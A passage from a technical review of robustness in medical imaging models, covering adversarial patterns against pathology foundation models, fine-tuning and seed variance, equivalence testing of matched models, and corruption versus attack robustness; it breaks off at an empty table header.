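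These gaps may partly reflect how closely each model resembles UNI2-h. The team also made a pattern on each of the other six main models, and every pattern lowered the accuracy of all seven. When they switched between several source models while making one pattern, the accuracy loss was more even across models not used as sources, but smaller on the source models.

Prov-GigaPath's advantage over Virchow2 was also fragile. The team added robustness tokens, extra trained inputs meant to keep a transformer's features stable under attack. Prov-GigaPath's clean accuracy rose slightly, to 97.2%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 48.7% to 9.96%. The original and defended versions are a matched pair in which the original is 39 points more accurate under attack. On UNI2-h, the same defence raised accuracy under attack by only 2 points.

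### How strong and how general the pattern is

The budget of 20 grey levels is 0.078 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is 2.5 times the common 8/255 and about 50 times the largest budget at which Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found a clear advantage for their ViT in 2022. Wang and colleagues call the pattern visually imperceptible but also report "clear visual perturbations" on tiles from a second collection.

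Random noise with the same 20-level limit barely affected the seven models, so the pattern's structure matters. The control was somewhat too weak, though, because the noise values were spread evenly between −20 and 20, while many of the pattern's values are at the limits, which makes its typical change larger. Shuffling the pattern's own values, as Xie and colleagues did in 2017, would have been a closer match.

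Adversarial patterns made for single tiles reduced UNI2-h's accuracy to 0% on those tiles but left it at 95% on others. A universal pattern, made for a whole tissue class, reduced accuracy to 29.8% on new tiles of that class. It is slightly weaker on any one image but works on nearly all of them.

It also worked on other collections. On tumour tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the 2025 version reports that accuracy fell by about 20% across the models, while the 2026 version reports drops of 16.1 to 51.6 points. The accuracy of two CNNs also fell on these tiles, from 87.2% to 57.5% for KimiaNet and from 51.0% to 11.6% for CSCO, but their clean scores are too far apart to show which is more robust.

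The overall effect on whole-slide results was smaller. The team used CONCH to make a pattern and applied it to SlideChat, which uses CONCH to answer questions about entire slides. SlideChat's overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, although its accuracy at predicting oestrogen receptor status fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. The team argues that damage to tiles accumulates across a slide. The small overall loss doesn't support that as a general rule, but SlideChat's low clean accuracy left less room for a large drop.

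Some of these models rank differently when tested on differences between hospitals. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the robustness index, which is high when a tile's nearest neighbours in feature space share its biology more than its hospital of origin. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports an index of 0.806 for Virchow2 and 0.375 for Prov-GigaPath on breast cancer slides, although their clean balanced accuracies are 98.8% and 97.9%. Under the universal pattern, however, Virchow2 did much worse than Prov-GigaPath.

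### How fine-tuning changes robustness

Hospitals and companies often fine-tune a foundation model, which means training it further for their own task. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning MedSAM and SAM-Med2D. It tests the fine-tuned models under common corruptions, such as noise, blur and rotation, but not under adversarial attack.

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Decoder tuning updates only the part that produces the mask, and an adapter adds small trainable layers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction from two thin matrices:

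$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 768 × 768, it has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 768 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 768, so LoRA trains 24,576 weights, about 4% as many.

The table gives IoU in percent over five datasets of skin, bowel, eye and brain images. The clean averages are recalculated from the individual datasets, and the losses are the paper's averages for corruptions that apply to every kind of image.

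| Fine-tuning | MedSAM, clean | MedSAM, loss in points | SAM-Med2D, clean | SAM-Med2D, loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 91.0 | 2.1 | 89.6 | 1.9 |
| Decoder only | 89.8 | 2.2 | 86.1 | 3.2 |
| Adapter | – | – | 88.0 | 2.9 |
| LoRA | 83.3 | 2.5 | 76.7 | 5.1 |

Cui and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning method affects robustness most, and that models fine-tuned with LoRA lose nearly twice as much as fully fine-tuned ones. Their conclusion fits SAM-Med2D far better than MedSAM, for which the method made little difference. On three of the five datasets, MedSAM lost less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

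The LoRA versions also don't match the fully tuned ones on clean data, scoring 8 points lower for MedSAM and 13 points lower for SAM-Med2D. All the methods used the same learning rate and 50 training epochs. LoRA often needs a higher learning rate, so these versions may have learned too little.

On the skin images, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D had similar clean IoU after LoRA, 92.6% and 92.1%, but MedSAM lost 1.5 points under the general corruptions and SAM-Med2D lost 10.6. This difference almost disappeared after full fine-tuning, when their clean scores were 95.3% and 94.4% and they lost 2.0 and 2.9 points.

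Training on degraded images can also produce a model that matches another model's clean score only on average. Li and colleagues combined MedSAM's encoder with a decoder designed for poor-quality photographs, then trained the decoder on deliberately degraded medical images. With point prompts, their model, RobustMedSAM, had an average Dice score of 0.620 on clean images, compared with 0.621 for the original SAM. On degraded images, RobustMedSAM scored 0.719 and SAM scored 0.613.

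The two models score differently on the individual datasets behind those averages. On clean images, RobustMedSAM leads SAM by 7.5 points on one skin-lesion dataset and trails it by 10.7 on breast ultrasound. RobustMedSAM also scores 10 points higher on degraded images than on clean ones, probably because the team calculated its segmentation loss only on degraded images. SAM had no such training, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the combined design from the benefit of training on the corruptions used in the test.

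## Networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of the training images, so training twice with different seeds produces two different networks, even with the same architecture, data and settings. When a study trains each architecture only once, the robustness gap it measures between two architectures combines the effect of architecture with random variation between the two training runs.

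The random seed alone can change a network's robustness considerably. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, but the share of images on which a network was provably robust differed by up to 83 points.

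There is less evidence for medical models. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained each of their pathology networks five times. Rodriguez and colleagues trained their networks ten times but also reshuffled the data each time, so the differences between their runs aren't due to the seed alone. Most other comparisons since 2018 report a single run.

### Underspecification and Rashomon sets

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently on other data. The two linear classifiers that use different pixels but agree on every clean image are a small example.

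Such a collection of near-equal models is a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define it relative to the best model found, $\hat f$:

$$R(\tau) = \{\, f : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \tau \,\}.$$

In the simplest version, $L$ is the average loss on the data and $\tau$ is a tolerance, typically equivalent to 1 to 3 points of accuracy. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) allows any number of scores. Two models belong to the same set if they differ by no more than a stated threshold on each chosen score, and they show "multiplicity" if they also differ by more than a threshold on another measure. If clean accuracy is the chosen score and robust accuracy is the other measure, two models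 that show multiplicity are a matched pair with a robustness gap.

Models in a Rashomon set can also disagree about individual patients. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on a two-class task can disagree on between 0% and 20% of the images. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) proposes averaging several members of the set and sending unstable cases to a human expert.

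In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, mostly on decision trees and linear models, an attack on one near-optimal model often failed on another. They see some benefit in this disagreement, because an institution could respond to an attack by switching models. Switching wouldn't stop an attacker who could also get the replacement's weights.

### Retinal photographs and skin conditions

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random seed. They tested the networks on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' AUROCs varied more on the images from the new camera type than on the ordinary ones (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007).

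The published plot gives each network's deviation from the group's mean in units of the standard deviation on the ordinary test. It therefore shows how much wider the spread became, but not how many AUROC points the networks gained or lost.

The spread would widen somewhat on the smaller set anyway, because scores on fewer images are noisier. If the ten networks' scores differed only because of sampling noise, their spread would be about √(3,712/287) = 3.6 times wider on that set. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary of the work, describes the spread on the new camera as wider than one would expect from standard validation.

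For the second case study, the team trained ten networks to recognize common skin conditions in photographs. Overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy within groups of patients with the same estimated skin type varied more. These groups are smaller than the full test set, so some of the extra variation may be sampling noise.

Neither case study involved an adversarial attack. Nobody designed the new camera to cause errors, and the skin-type test doesn't alter the images. The results make it plausible that the seed affects adversarial robustness in medical models, but they don't measure how much.

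### Noise and provable robustness across seeds

The largest medical experiment on repeated training tested networks against ordinary scanner noise. In *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 100 times to tell which of four body regions a CT slice shows. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 99% or higher for every region. They then scanned a human-sized dummy 150 times per region at a low radiation dose, which makes images noisier.

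In these 2023 tests, 14 of the 100 networks changed their answers and the other 86 never did. On head and neck scans, the rate of changed answers averaged 5.2% across all 100 networks. If the 14 fragile networks account for all of those changes, they changed their answers on about 37% of those scans on average.

A high clean score didn't protect against this. Before the repeated trainings, Peng and colleagues had trained ten networks on slightly different portions of the data and picked the one with the best F1 score. Under the same noise, that network mistook the dummy's chest for its abdomen in 86 of 150 scans. However, the experiment used only one slice per region and scanned a dummy rather than patients.

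Le and Cao's experiment is closer to an adversarial test. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a network's answer. The table gives the share of 100 test images for which the verifier succeeded, over ten networks per dataset. The Mars networks, which detect frost in images of the planet's surface, had accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

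| Images | Budget ε | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The spread on the digits looks less extreme when measured in the budget ε. Between budgets of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the budget a network tolerates, or a seventh of 0.007. The same calculation for the Mars networks at 0.0009 also gives about a seventh, so the seed changed the tolerated budget only modestly in both cases.

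This helps reconcile the result with *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), which found that the adversarial directions of networks trained on digit images varied only slightly across five seeds. The distance to the decision boundary varied less across seeds for the same image than across images for the same seed.

Two features of Le and Cao's design may have widened the spread. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached a fixed level, so the networks may have trained for different lengths of time. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, and a failed proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. Some networks may have been harder to verify without being less robust.

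### How many runs a robustness gap needs

If an architecture's robust accuracy has a standard deviation of σ across runs, the difference between two of its runs has a standard deviation of √2σ. About 95% of such differences are smaller than 2.8σ.

If σ is 2 points, a gap of 6 points between two single runs is unlikely to be due to chance. If σ is 10 points, which is within the range Rodriguez and colleagues found for their ResNets on skin images, two runs of the same architecture could easily differ by 20 points or more. In 2018, Paschali and colleagues found a gap of about that size between their DenseNet and UNet, with one run of each.

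Averaging $k$ runs of each architecture lowers the limit to 2.8σ/√k. When σ is 10 points, ten runs of each reduce it from 28 to about 9 points.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *RobMedNAS* how selection can add to the difficulty. They searched automatically for robust UNet designs that turn brain MRI into synthetic CT, and used the Dice score to measure the overlap between real and synthetic bone. On clean images, a handcrafted UNet scored 0.786 and the best design from the search scored 0.782. Under FGSM attack, the handcrafted UNet scored 0.539 and the design from the search scored 0.712, a gap of 17 points.

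The winning design was chosen as the most robust of 15 candidates on the same seven test patients, while the handcrafted UNet was not selected this way. The best of 15 randomly chosen designs, picked in the same way, scored 0.651 under attack, although its clean score was lower. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the winner with 11 different seeds and attacked each copy. They describe no such repeats for the handcrafted UNet in their methods, and comparing the architectures requires repeats for both.

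Seed variation doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which of two finished networks is more robust, because their weights are already fixed. Choosing the seed that scores best is still risky if the same test images are used for both the choice and the final score. When Le and Cao split their 100 images in half, the networks' scores on the two halves were closely correlated for digits (at least 0.97) but only weakly for Mars at some attack budgets (as low as 0.31). However, each half had only 50 images, so sampling noise alone could hide a real difference between the Mars networks.

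### When two clean scores count as equal

The clean scores of a matched pair are uncertain too. If a classifier gets 90% of 500 test images right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} = 0.0134,$$

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±2.6 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 3,500 images. Several images from the same patient count for less than the same number from different patients, because their errors tend to go together.

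Testing both models on the same images helps, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number of images that only model A gets right, $c$ the number that only model B gets right, and $n$ the size of the test set. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

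Suppose A gets 450 of 500 images right and B gets 440, with $b = 30$ images that only A gets right and $c = 20$ that only B does. A leads by 2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.8. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but it also includes leads of more than 4 points, so the result doesn't justify calling the models equal. If the test set is small enough, almost any two models will show no significant difference.

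A large p-value doesn't show that two models are equally good. In 2022, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared a ResNet and a ViT on clean kidney slides and found a p-value of 0.98 for the difference in AUROC. Because a p-value is calculated by assuming there is no real difference, this doesn't mean there was a 98% chance that the two were equally good.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof:

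1. Before seeing the scores, choose a margin $m$, the largest difference that would be unimportant.
2. Test whether the data rule out that A is better by $m$ or more, at the 5% level.
3. Test whether the data rule out that B is better by $m$ or more, also at the 5% level.
4. Call the models equivalent only if both possibilities are ruled out.

This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between $-m$ and $m$. The examples below all use 500 test images and a margin of 2 points.

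| Only A right | Only B right | A's lead in points | 95% interval | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0 | −2.1 to 2.1 | No | −1.8 to 1.8 | Yes |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | −3.5 to 3.5 | No | −2.9 to 2.9 | No |
| 30 | 20 | 2 | −0.8 to 4.8 | No | −0.3 to 4.3 | No |
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 0.2 to 3.8 | Yes | 0.5 to 3.5 | No |

The second pair has identical accuracies, but the models disagree so often that 500 images aren't enough to establish equivalence. Papers on matched models rarely report how often the models disagree, so a reader usually can't run this test on published scores.

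For Dice scores, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B}{n}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of each model's scores across scans and $r$ is the correlation between them. Malik and colleagues' SwinUNETR and UMamba-B differed by 0.3 points of clean Dice on 12 abdominal scans in 2024. If both standard deviations were 0.10 and the correlation 0.67, the 90% interval would extend about 4 points on either side of that difference. The two models could pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, but not one with a margin of 2.

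### Claims of superiority in medical imaging

Most medical imaging papers claim that a new model is better. The uncertainty that undermines claims of equal performance undermines this claim too. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 classification and segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for statistical significance.

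For the 174 papers with enough information, the team estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. This probability can't exceed 50%, because the first-ranked method scored higher. It was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

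The main reason is that the leads are tiny, with a median of 0.01 in both accuracy and Dice. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated that supporting a lead that small would take at least 4,000 images for classification and about 620 for segmentation.

The team didn't know how often both models were right on the same image, so they assumed 67%, the median in a separate set of experiments. This assumption is pessimistic for accurate classifiers. Two models with accuracies of 90% and 89% must both be right on at least 79% of images, so the team would have used 79% for such a pair. That figure implies that the two models never fail on the same image, which is implausible when some images are hard for all models.

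With 500 images, this assumption gives a false-claim probability of about 31%. If the models disagreed on only 25 images, the probability would be about 16%, still far above 5%. The main finding therefore probably holds, but the share of classification papers with a probability above 30% may be too high. Researchers can avoid the assumption by uploading their scores for each case to DKFZ's *Claims Reloaded*, an online tool based on the study.

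### Adding the seed to the calculation

Christodoulou and colleagues' estimate covers the luck of the test images but not the luck of training. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, a workshop paper, added the second kind. For segmentation, the new standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{new}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2,$$

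where each $\delta$ is the standard deviation of a model's average score across seeds. Earlier studies that they collected had found values from 0.002 to 0.024 in Dice or AUROC, and Sanchez and colleagues used 0.01 for both models.

A larger test set reduces the first term but not the other two. Even with unlimited test images, the standard error can't fall below √2 × 0.01 = 0.014, so a lead of less than about 2.3 points leaves a false-claim probability above 5%. In the team's simulations, which used finite test sets, a confident claim needed a lead of more than 3 points. With fewer than 100 scans, a segmentation model needed a lead of more than 0.04 in Dice. With fewer than 300 images, even a 6-point lead in accuracy wasn't enough for a classifier.

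The same arithmetic limits claims that two architectures are equally accurate. With one run of each and a seed spread of 1 point, no test set is large enough to show that they are equivalent within 2 points. Five runs of each would reduce the seed's part of the 90% interval from ±2.3 to about ±1.0 points. Averaging the predictions of several networks also reduces the variation between seeds. It cut the spread in AUROC from 0.024 to 0.005 in a study on lymph node metastases, one of those that Sanchez and colleagues collected.

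These thresholds may be too strict for clean scores. The seed spreads come from test sets of only 16 to 188 cases, and Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that the spread would probably be smaller on larger ones. Le and Cao cite a 2023 result by Jordan, who found that networks whose seeds gave high scores on one test set did no better than others, on average, on a second (the correlation was 3.1%). Much of the seed's apparent effect on clean accuracy may therefore be sampling noise, which the formula's first term already includes.

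Networks that differ only in their random seed may still differ in robustness. In Le and Cao's digit experiment, the networks had almost identical clean accuracies, but those that were more robust on one half of the images were also more robust on the other half, so the seeds had produced consistent differences in robustness.

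## Adversarial robustness and performance on degraded or outside images

A gap in adversarial robustness would matter more to hospitals if it also predicted which model performs better on poor images. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero point out that, in routine use, a compact medical model is more likely to be given images acquired in varying ways than to be attacked by someone with access to its weights.

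The most direct medical test is *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026). Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images in all five tasks and raised it on corrupted images in four. In other studies, attack-resistant models did no better than ordinary ones on high-contrast images or images from a new hospital.

### Robust and nonrobust features

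Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that are real but fragile. They defined a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

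$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] > 0.$$

It is robust if that remains true after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is nonrobust. In the opening example, linear classifier A uses one strong pixel and linear classifier B adds up 100 faint ones. After scaling, both scores have a usefulness of 1. An attack at 8/255 lowers this to 0.94 for A and −0.57 for B, so B's feature is nonrobust at that budget. An attack at 4/255 lowers B's usefulness only to 0.22, so the same feature counts as robust at that smaller budget.

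These classifiers also show why resistance to attacks doesn't determine how well a model handles poor images. Brightening every pixel by 0.03 adds 3 to B's score, which makes B classify every healthy image as diseased, while A's answers don't change. But a speck of dust that blackens the first pixel makes A classify every image as healthy, while B is unaffected because it doesn't use that pixel.

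### Training on nonrobust features alone

Mouton and colleagues first tested whether medical images contain useful nonrobust features. They used five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images, and adapted an experiment from Ilyas and colleagues:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, pick a target class at random.
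3. Alter the image with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 until the network gives the target class as its answer.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary test images with the correct labels.

To a pathologist, the new training set would look like the old one with the labels scrambled. An image that plainly shows tumour might be labelled as muscle. The visible, robust features no longer predict the label, so the new network can learn only from the faint patterns the attack added.

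The new network learned a good deal from them. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 59.2% on PathMNIST, which has nine classes of bowel tissue, where guessing would give 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class chest X-ray task, it was 81.6%.

Another possible explanation is that the attack also slightly strengthens the target class's robust features. Ilyas and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with a second version that gave each class the same wrong target every time. Robust features then indicated the wrong class, yet the new network still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 63.3% for random targets. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets and don't specify whether they excluded the true class when picking them. If they did, the target was always the opposite class, because there were only two. Visible signs of pneumonia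 would then have been paired with the wrong label in training, which would make the 81.6% especially strong evidence.

The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works through such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

### Clean, corrupted and attacked images

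For the opposite test, Mouton and colleagues trained networks to rely mainly on robust features. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with the loss

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(y, f(x)\big) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second, weighted by $\beta = 5$, penalises any difference between the predicted probabilities for the clean image and its attacked version. The budget was again 4/255.

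The corrupted images came from *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), which added artefacts suited to each kind of image, at several severities, to 12 MedMNIST datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. Dashes mark scores that Mouton and colleagues published only in a chart.

| Task | Ordinary, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | Adversarial training, corrupted | Adversarial training, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
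|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | 88.6 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.9 | 72.6 | 27.7 | 60.9 | 59.0 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | – | 83.7 | – | – | 73.9 |
| OrganSMNIST (CT slices) | – | 73.7 | – | – | 67.9 |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | – | 74.8 | – | – | 64.8 |

Under AutoAttack, the ordinary networks scored zero or almost zero on every task, though the paper doesn't explain how the team handled AutoAttack's targeted loss on the two tasks with only two classes. Adversarial training lowered scores on clean images by 2 to 12 points across the five tasks, but on most tasks it raised scores on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points.

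The largest gain was on OctMNIST, where the ordinary network scored 27.7% on corrupted images, barely better than guessing among the four classes. The team had also shrunk all the images to 32 × 32 pixels, and blur or compression may do more harm at that size than on a full scan. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticises MedMNIST-C for its low resolution and introduces a benchmark with larger images.

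PneumoniaMNIST is the exception, because the adversarially trained network wasn't the best on its corrupted images. The network trained only on nonrobust features did well on those images, so features that an attack can reverse can evidently still survive corruptions such as blur or noise.

### What a matched version would need

The adversarially trained networks scored lower on clean images than the ordinary ones, by 12.5 points on PathMNIST and 10.3 on OctMNIST, so higher clean accuracy can't explain their gains on corrupted images. But because the networks weren't matched on clean accuracy, the results don't show whether, of two equally accurate models, the one that resists attacks better will also handle poor-quality images better.

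Researchers could test this with TRADES, where lowering $\beta$ or the training budget gives clean accuracy more weight. They would train networks at a range of settings, with several seeds for each, and keep those whose clean scores pass an equivalence test against the ordinary network. They would then check whether the more attack-resistant of these also do better on corrupted images. The comparison should include an ordinary network trained on blurred and noisy images, because Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that such training might have narrowed their gap.

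Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues showed in 2022 that such pairs are feasible, using kidney-slide ResNets. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) reports no significant loss of performance on a set of 191,027 chest X-rays. That team used dual batch normalisation, which keeps separate scaling statistics for clean and adversarial images.

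Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, came closest to a matched test. They trained five networks per method on 6,432 chest X-rays labelled as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on clean images and gave the best accuracy under strong PGD attacks. But both the adversarially trained and the ordinary networks were sensitive to increased contrast in the test images. The team measured this sensitivity with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and the truth, so the increased contrast could have harmed accuracy, confidence or both.

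They fixed this by adding images with altered contrast to adversarial training, which did not make networks tolerant of contrast changes on its own. The resulting networks had low Brier scores on both clean and high-contrast X-rays, but were 3 to 5 points less accurate under the stronger attacks than networks given adversarial training alone.

On everyday photographs too, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training could make networks much worse on corrupted images, especially under fog and contrast changes. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) was more favourable to plain adversarial training. An average over many corruptions, such as Mouton and colleagues', can hide a drop in performance on one of them.

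### Rankings that reverse

The ZACH-ViT study by Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero includes three small networks with nearly equal clean scores on PneumoniaMNIST. ABMIL and TransMIL both divide an image into parts, then combine the evidence from those parts using a weighted average (ABMIL) or a transformer (TransMIL). The corruptions were noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and blanked-out patches. The scores are AUROCs averaged over five seeds.

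| Network | Clean | Corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.804 | 0.753 | 0.316 | 0.309 |
| TransMIL | 0.808 | 0.774 | 0.301 | 0.242 |
| ZACH-ViT | 0.813 | 0.775 | 0.282 | 0.231 |

ABMIL is the best of the three under both attacks and the worst on corrupted images. It differs from ZACH-ViT by about 2.5 standard errors under PGD and 2.3 under corruptions, so the reversal is suggestive but could still be due to chance. All three networks do worse than guessing under attack, so ABMIL's lead there has little practical use.

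Across all seven of the study's datasets, the four networks' average ranks followed the same order on corrupted images as on clean ones. The order was different under PGD, with ABMIL first. The image corruptions were mild enough for ZACH-ViT to keep 92% of its clean score, so the corrupted scores mostly reflected clean performance. Mouton and colleagues tested far more damaging corruptions, and the clean ranking reversed in their tests.

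Even without attacks, which of two models is more robust can depend on how the images are degraded. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026) compared a U-Net with an Attention U-Net, which filters the information passing through its skip connections. On clean images, their Dice scores for whole brain tumours were 0.988 for U-Net and 0.990 for Attention U-Net. Attention U-Net scored higher under medium-severity noise (0.486 against 0.323), but U-Net scored higher under a medium-severity contrast shift (0.393 against 0.241). Under the other six corruptions, their scores differed by at most 0.004.

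The scans came from a simulator and had cleaner tissue contrast and less varied anatomy than scans of real patients. The test set had ten simulated heads, and the paper describes one training run per network. The results are therefore weak evidence of how either design would perform in a hospital, but they show that a matched pair can have robustness gaps in opposite directions.

How the team ran the network mattered more than its design. Under noise, Attention U-Net had a Dice score of 0.486 on all 400 test slices without averaging. It scored 0.911 on 120 slices that contain tumour when the team averaged 30 predictions, each made with some internal units randomly switched off. Averaging didn't help with contrast changes, where the score was 0.205.

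### Worst cases and typical cases

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that worst-case tests are often the wrong ones for medicine. An attack asks whether any harmful perturbation exists within the budget. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the model is still right after a random perturbation:

$$\text{PR}(x, \varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\Big], \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

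The term in brackets is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the distribution of perturbations. In practice, an evaluator draws many perturbations from $P$ and counts the correct answers.

The two measures can differ widely for the same model. At 8/255, linear classifier B has a robust accuracy of zero, but independent random changes of up to that size in each pixel almost never flip its answer, so its probabilistic robustness is practically 100%. Probabilistic robustness also depends heavily on the choice of $P$. If all the pixels brighten or darken together by a random amount of up to 8 levels, B is right only 82% of the time.

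The team tested two ResNets on PathMNIST under six kinds of corruption. ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images and more robust to defocus (72.3% against 66.0%), but the two were almost level under motion blur (40.7% and 40.2%) and changes in colour saturation (76.9% and 77.0%). The study included no adversarial attacks, so it supports using the measure but doesn't show how robustness to corruption relates to adversarial robustness in medical models.

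In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured adversarial and probabilistic robustness in 229 networks trained on everyday images and digits. They concluded that adversarial training also improves probabilistic robustness, while training on random perturbations gives little protection against attacks. The table shows four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with uniform random noise of up to 0.08 or 0.12 per pixel (about 20 or 31 grey levels). PRBench calculates probabilistic robustness only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The last two columns multiply it by clean accuracy, which gives roughly the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under noise. All values are percentages.

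| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR at 0.08 | PR at 0.12 | All images, 0.08 | All images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0 | 76.2 | 47.1 | 72.3 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0 | 90.9 | 70.5 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | – | 96.2 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 46.3 | 97.9 | 94.9 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

The first two networks are a matched pair. Both score zero under AutoAttack, but their probabilistic robustness under the stronger noise differs by 23 points.

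The adversarially trained network has the highest probabilistic robustness, partly because the measure ignores the 16% of images that the network gets wrong without any noise. Over all test images, the network trained on Gaussian noise does about 8 points better at the lower noise level and equally well at the higher one. If noise is the only concern, training on noise would be the better choice here, and it also takes less compute.

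### Moving to another hospital

Images from another hospital can differ in staining, scanner and patients all at once. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial training under such a change. They trained networks to find tumour in tissue images from four hospitals in the CAMELYON17 collection, then tested them on images from a fifth. The two adversarial methods were TRADES and training on an equal mix of clean and PGD images. Their results below are accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over repeated runs, and the attack budget was 2/255.

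| Training | Clean, original hospitals | Clean, new hospital | AutoAttack, original hospitals | AutoAttack, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
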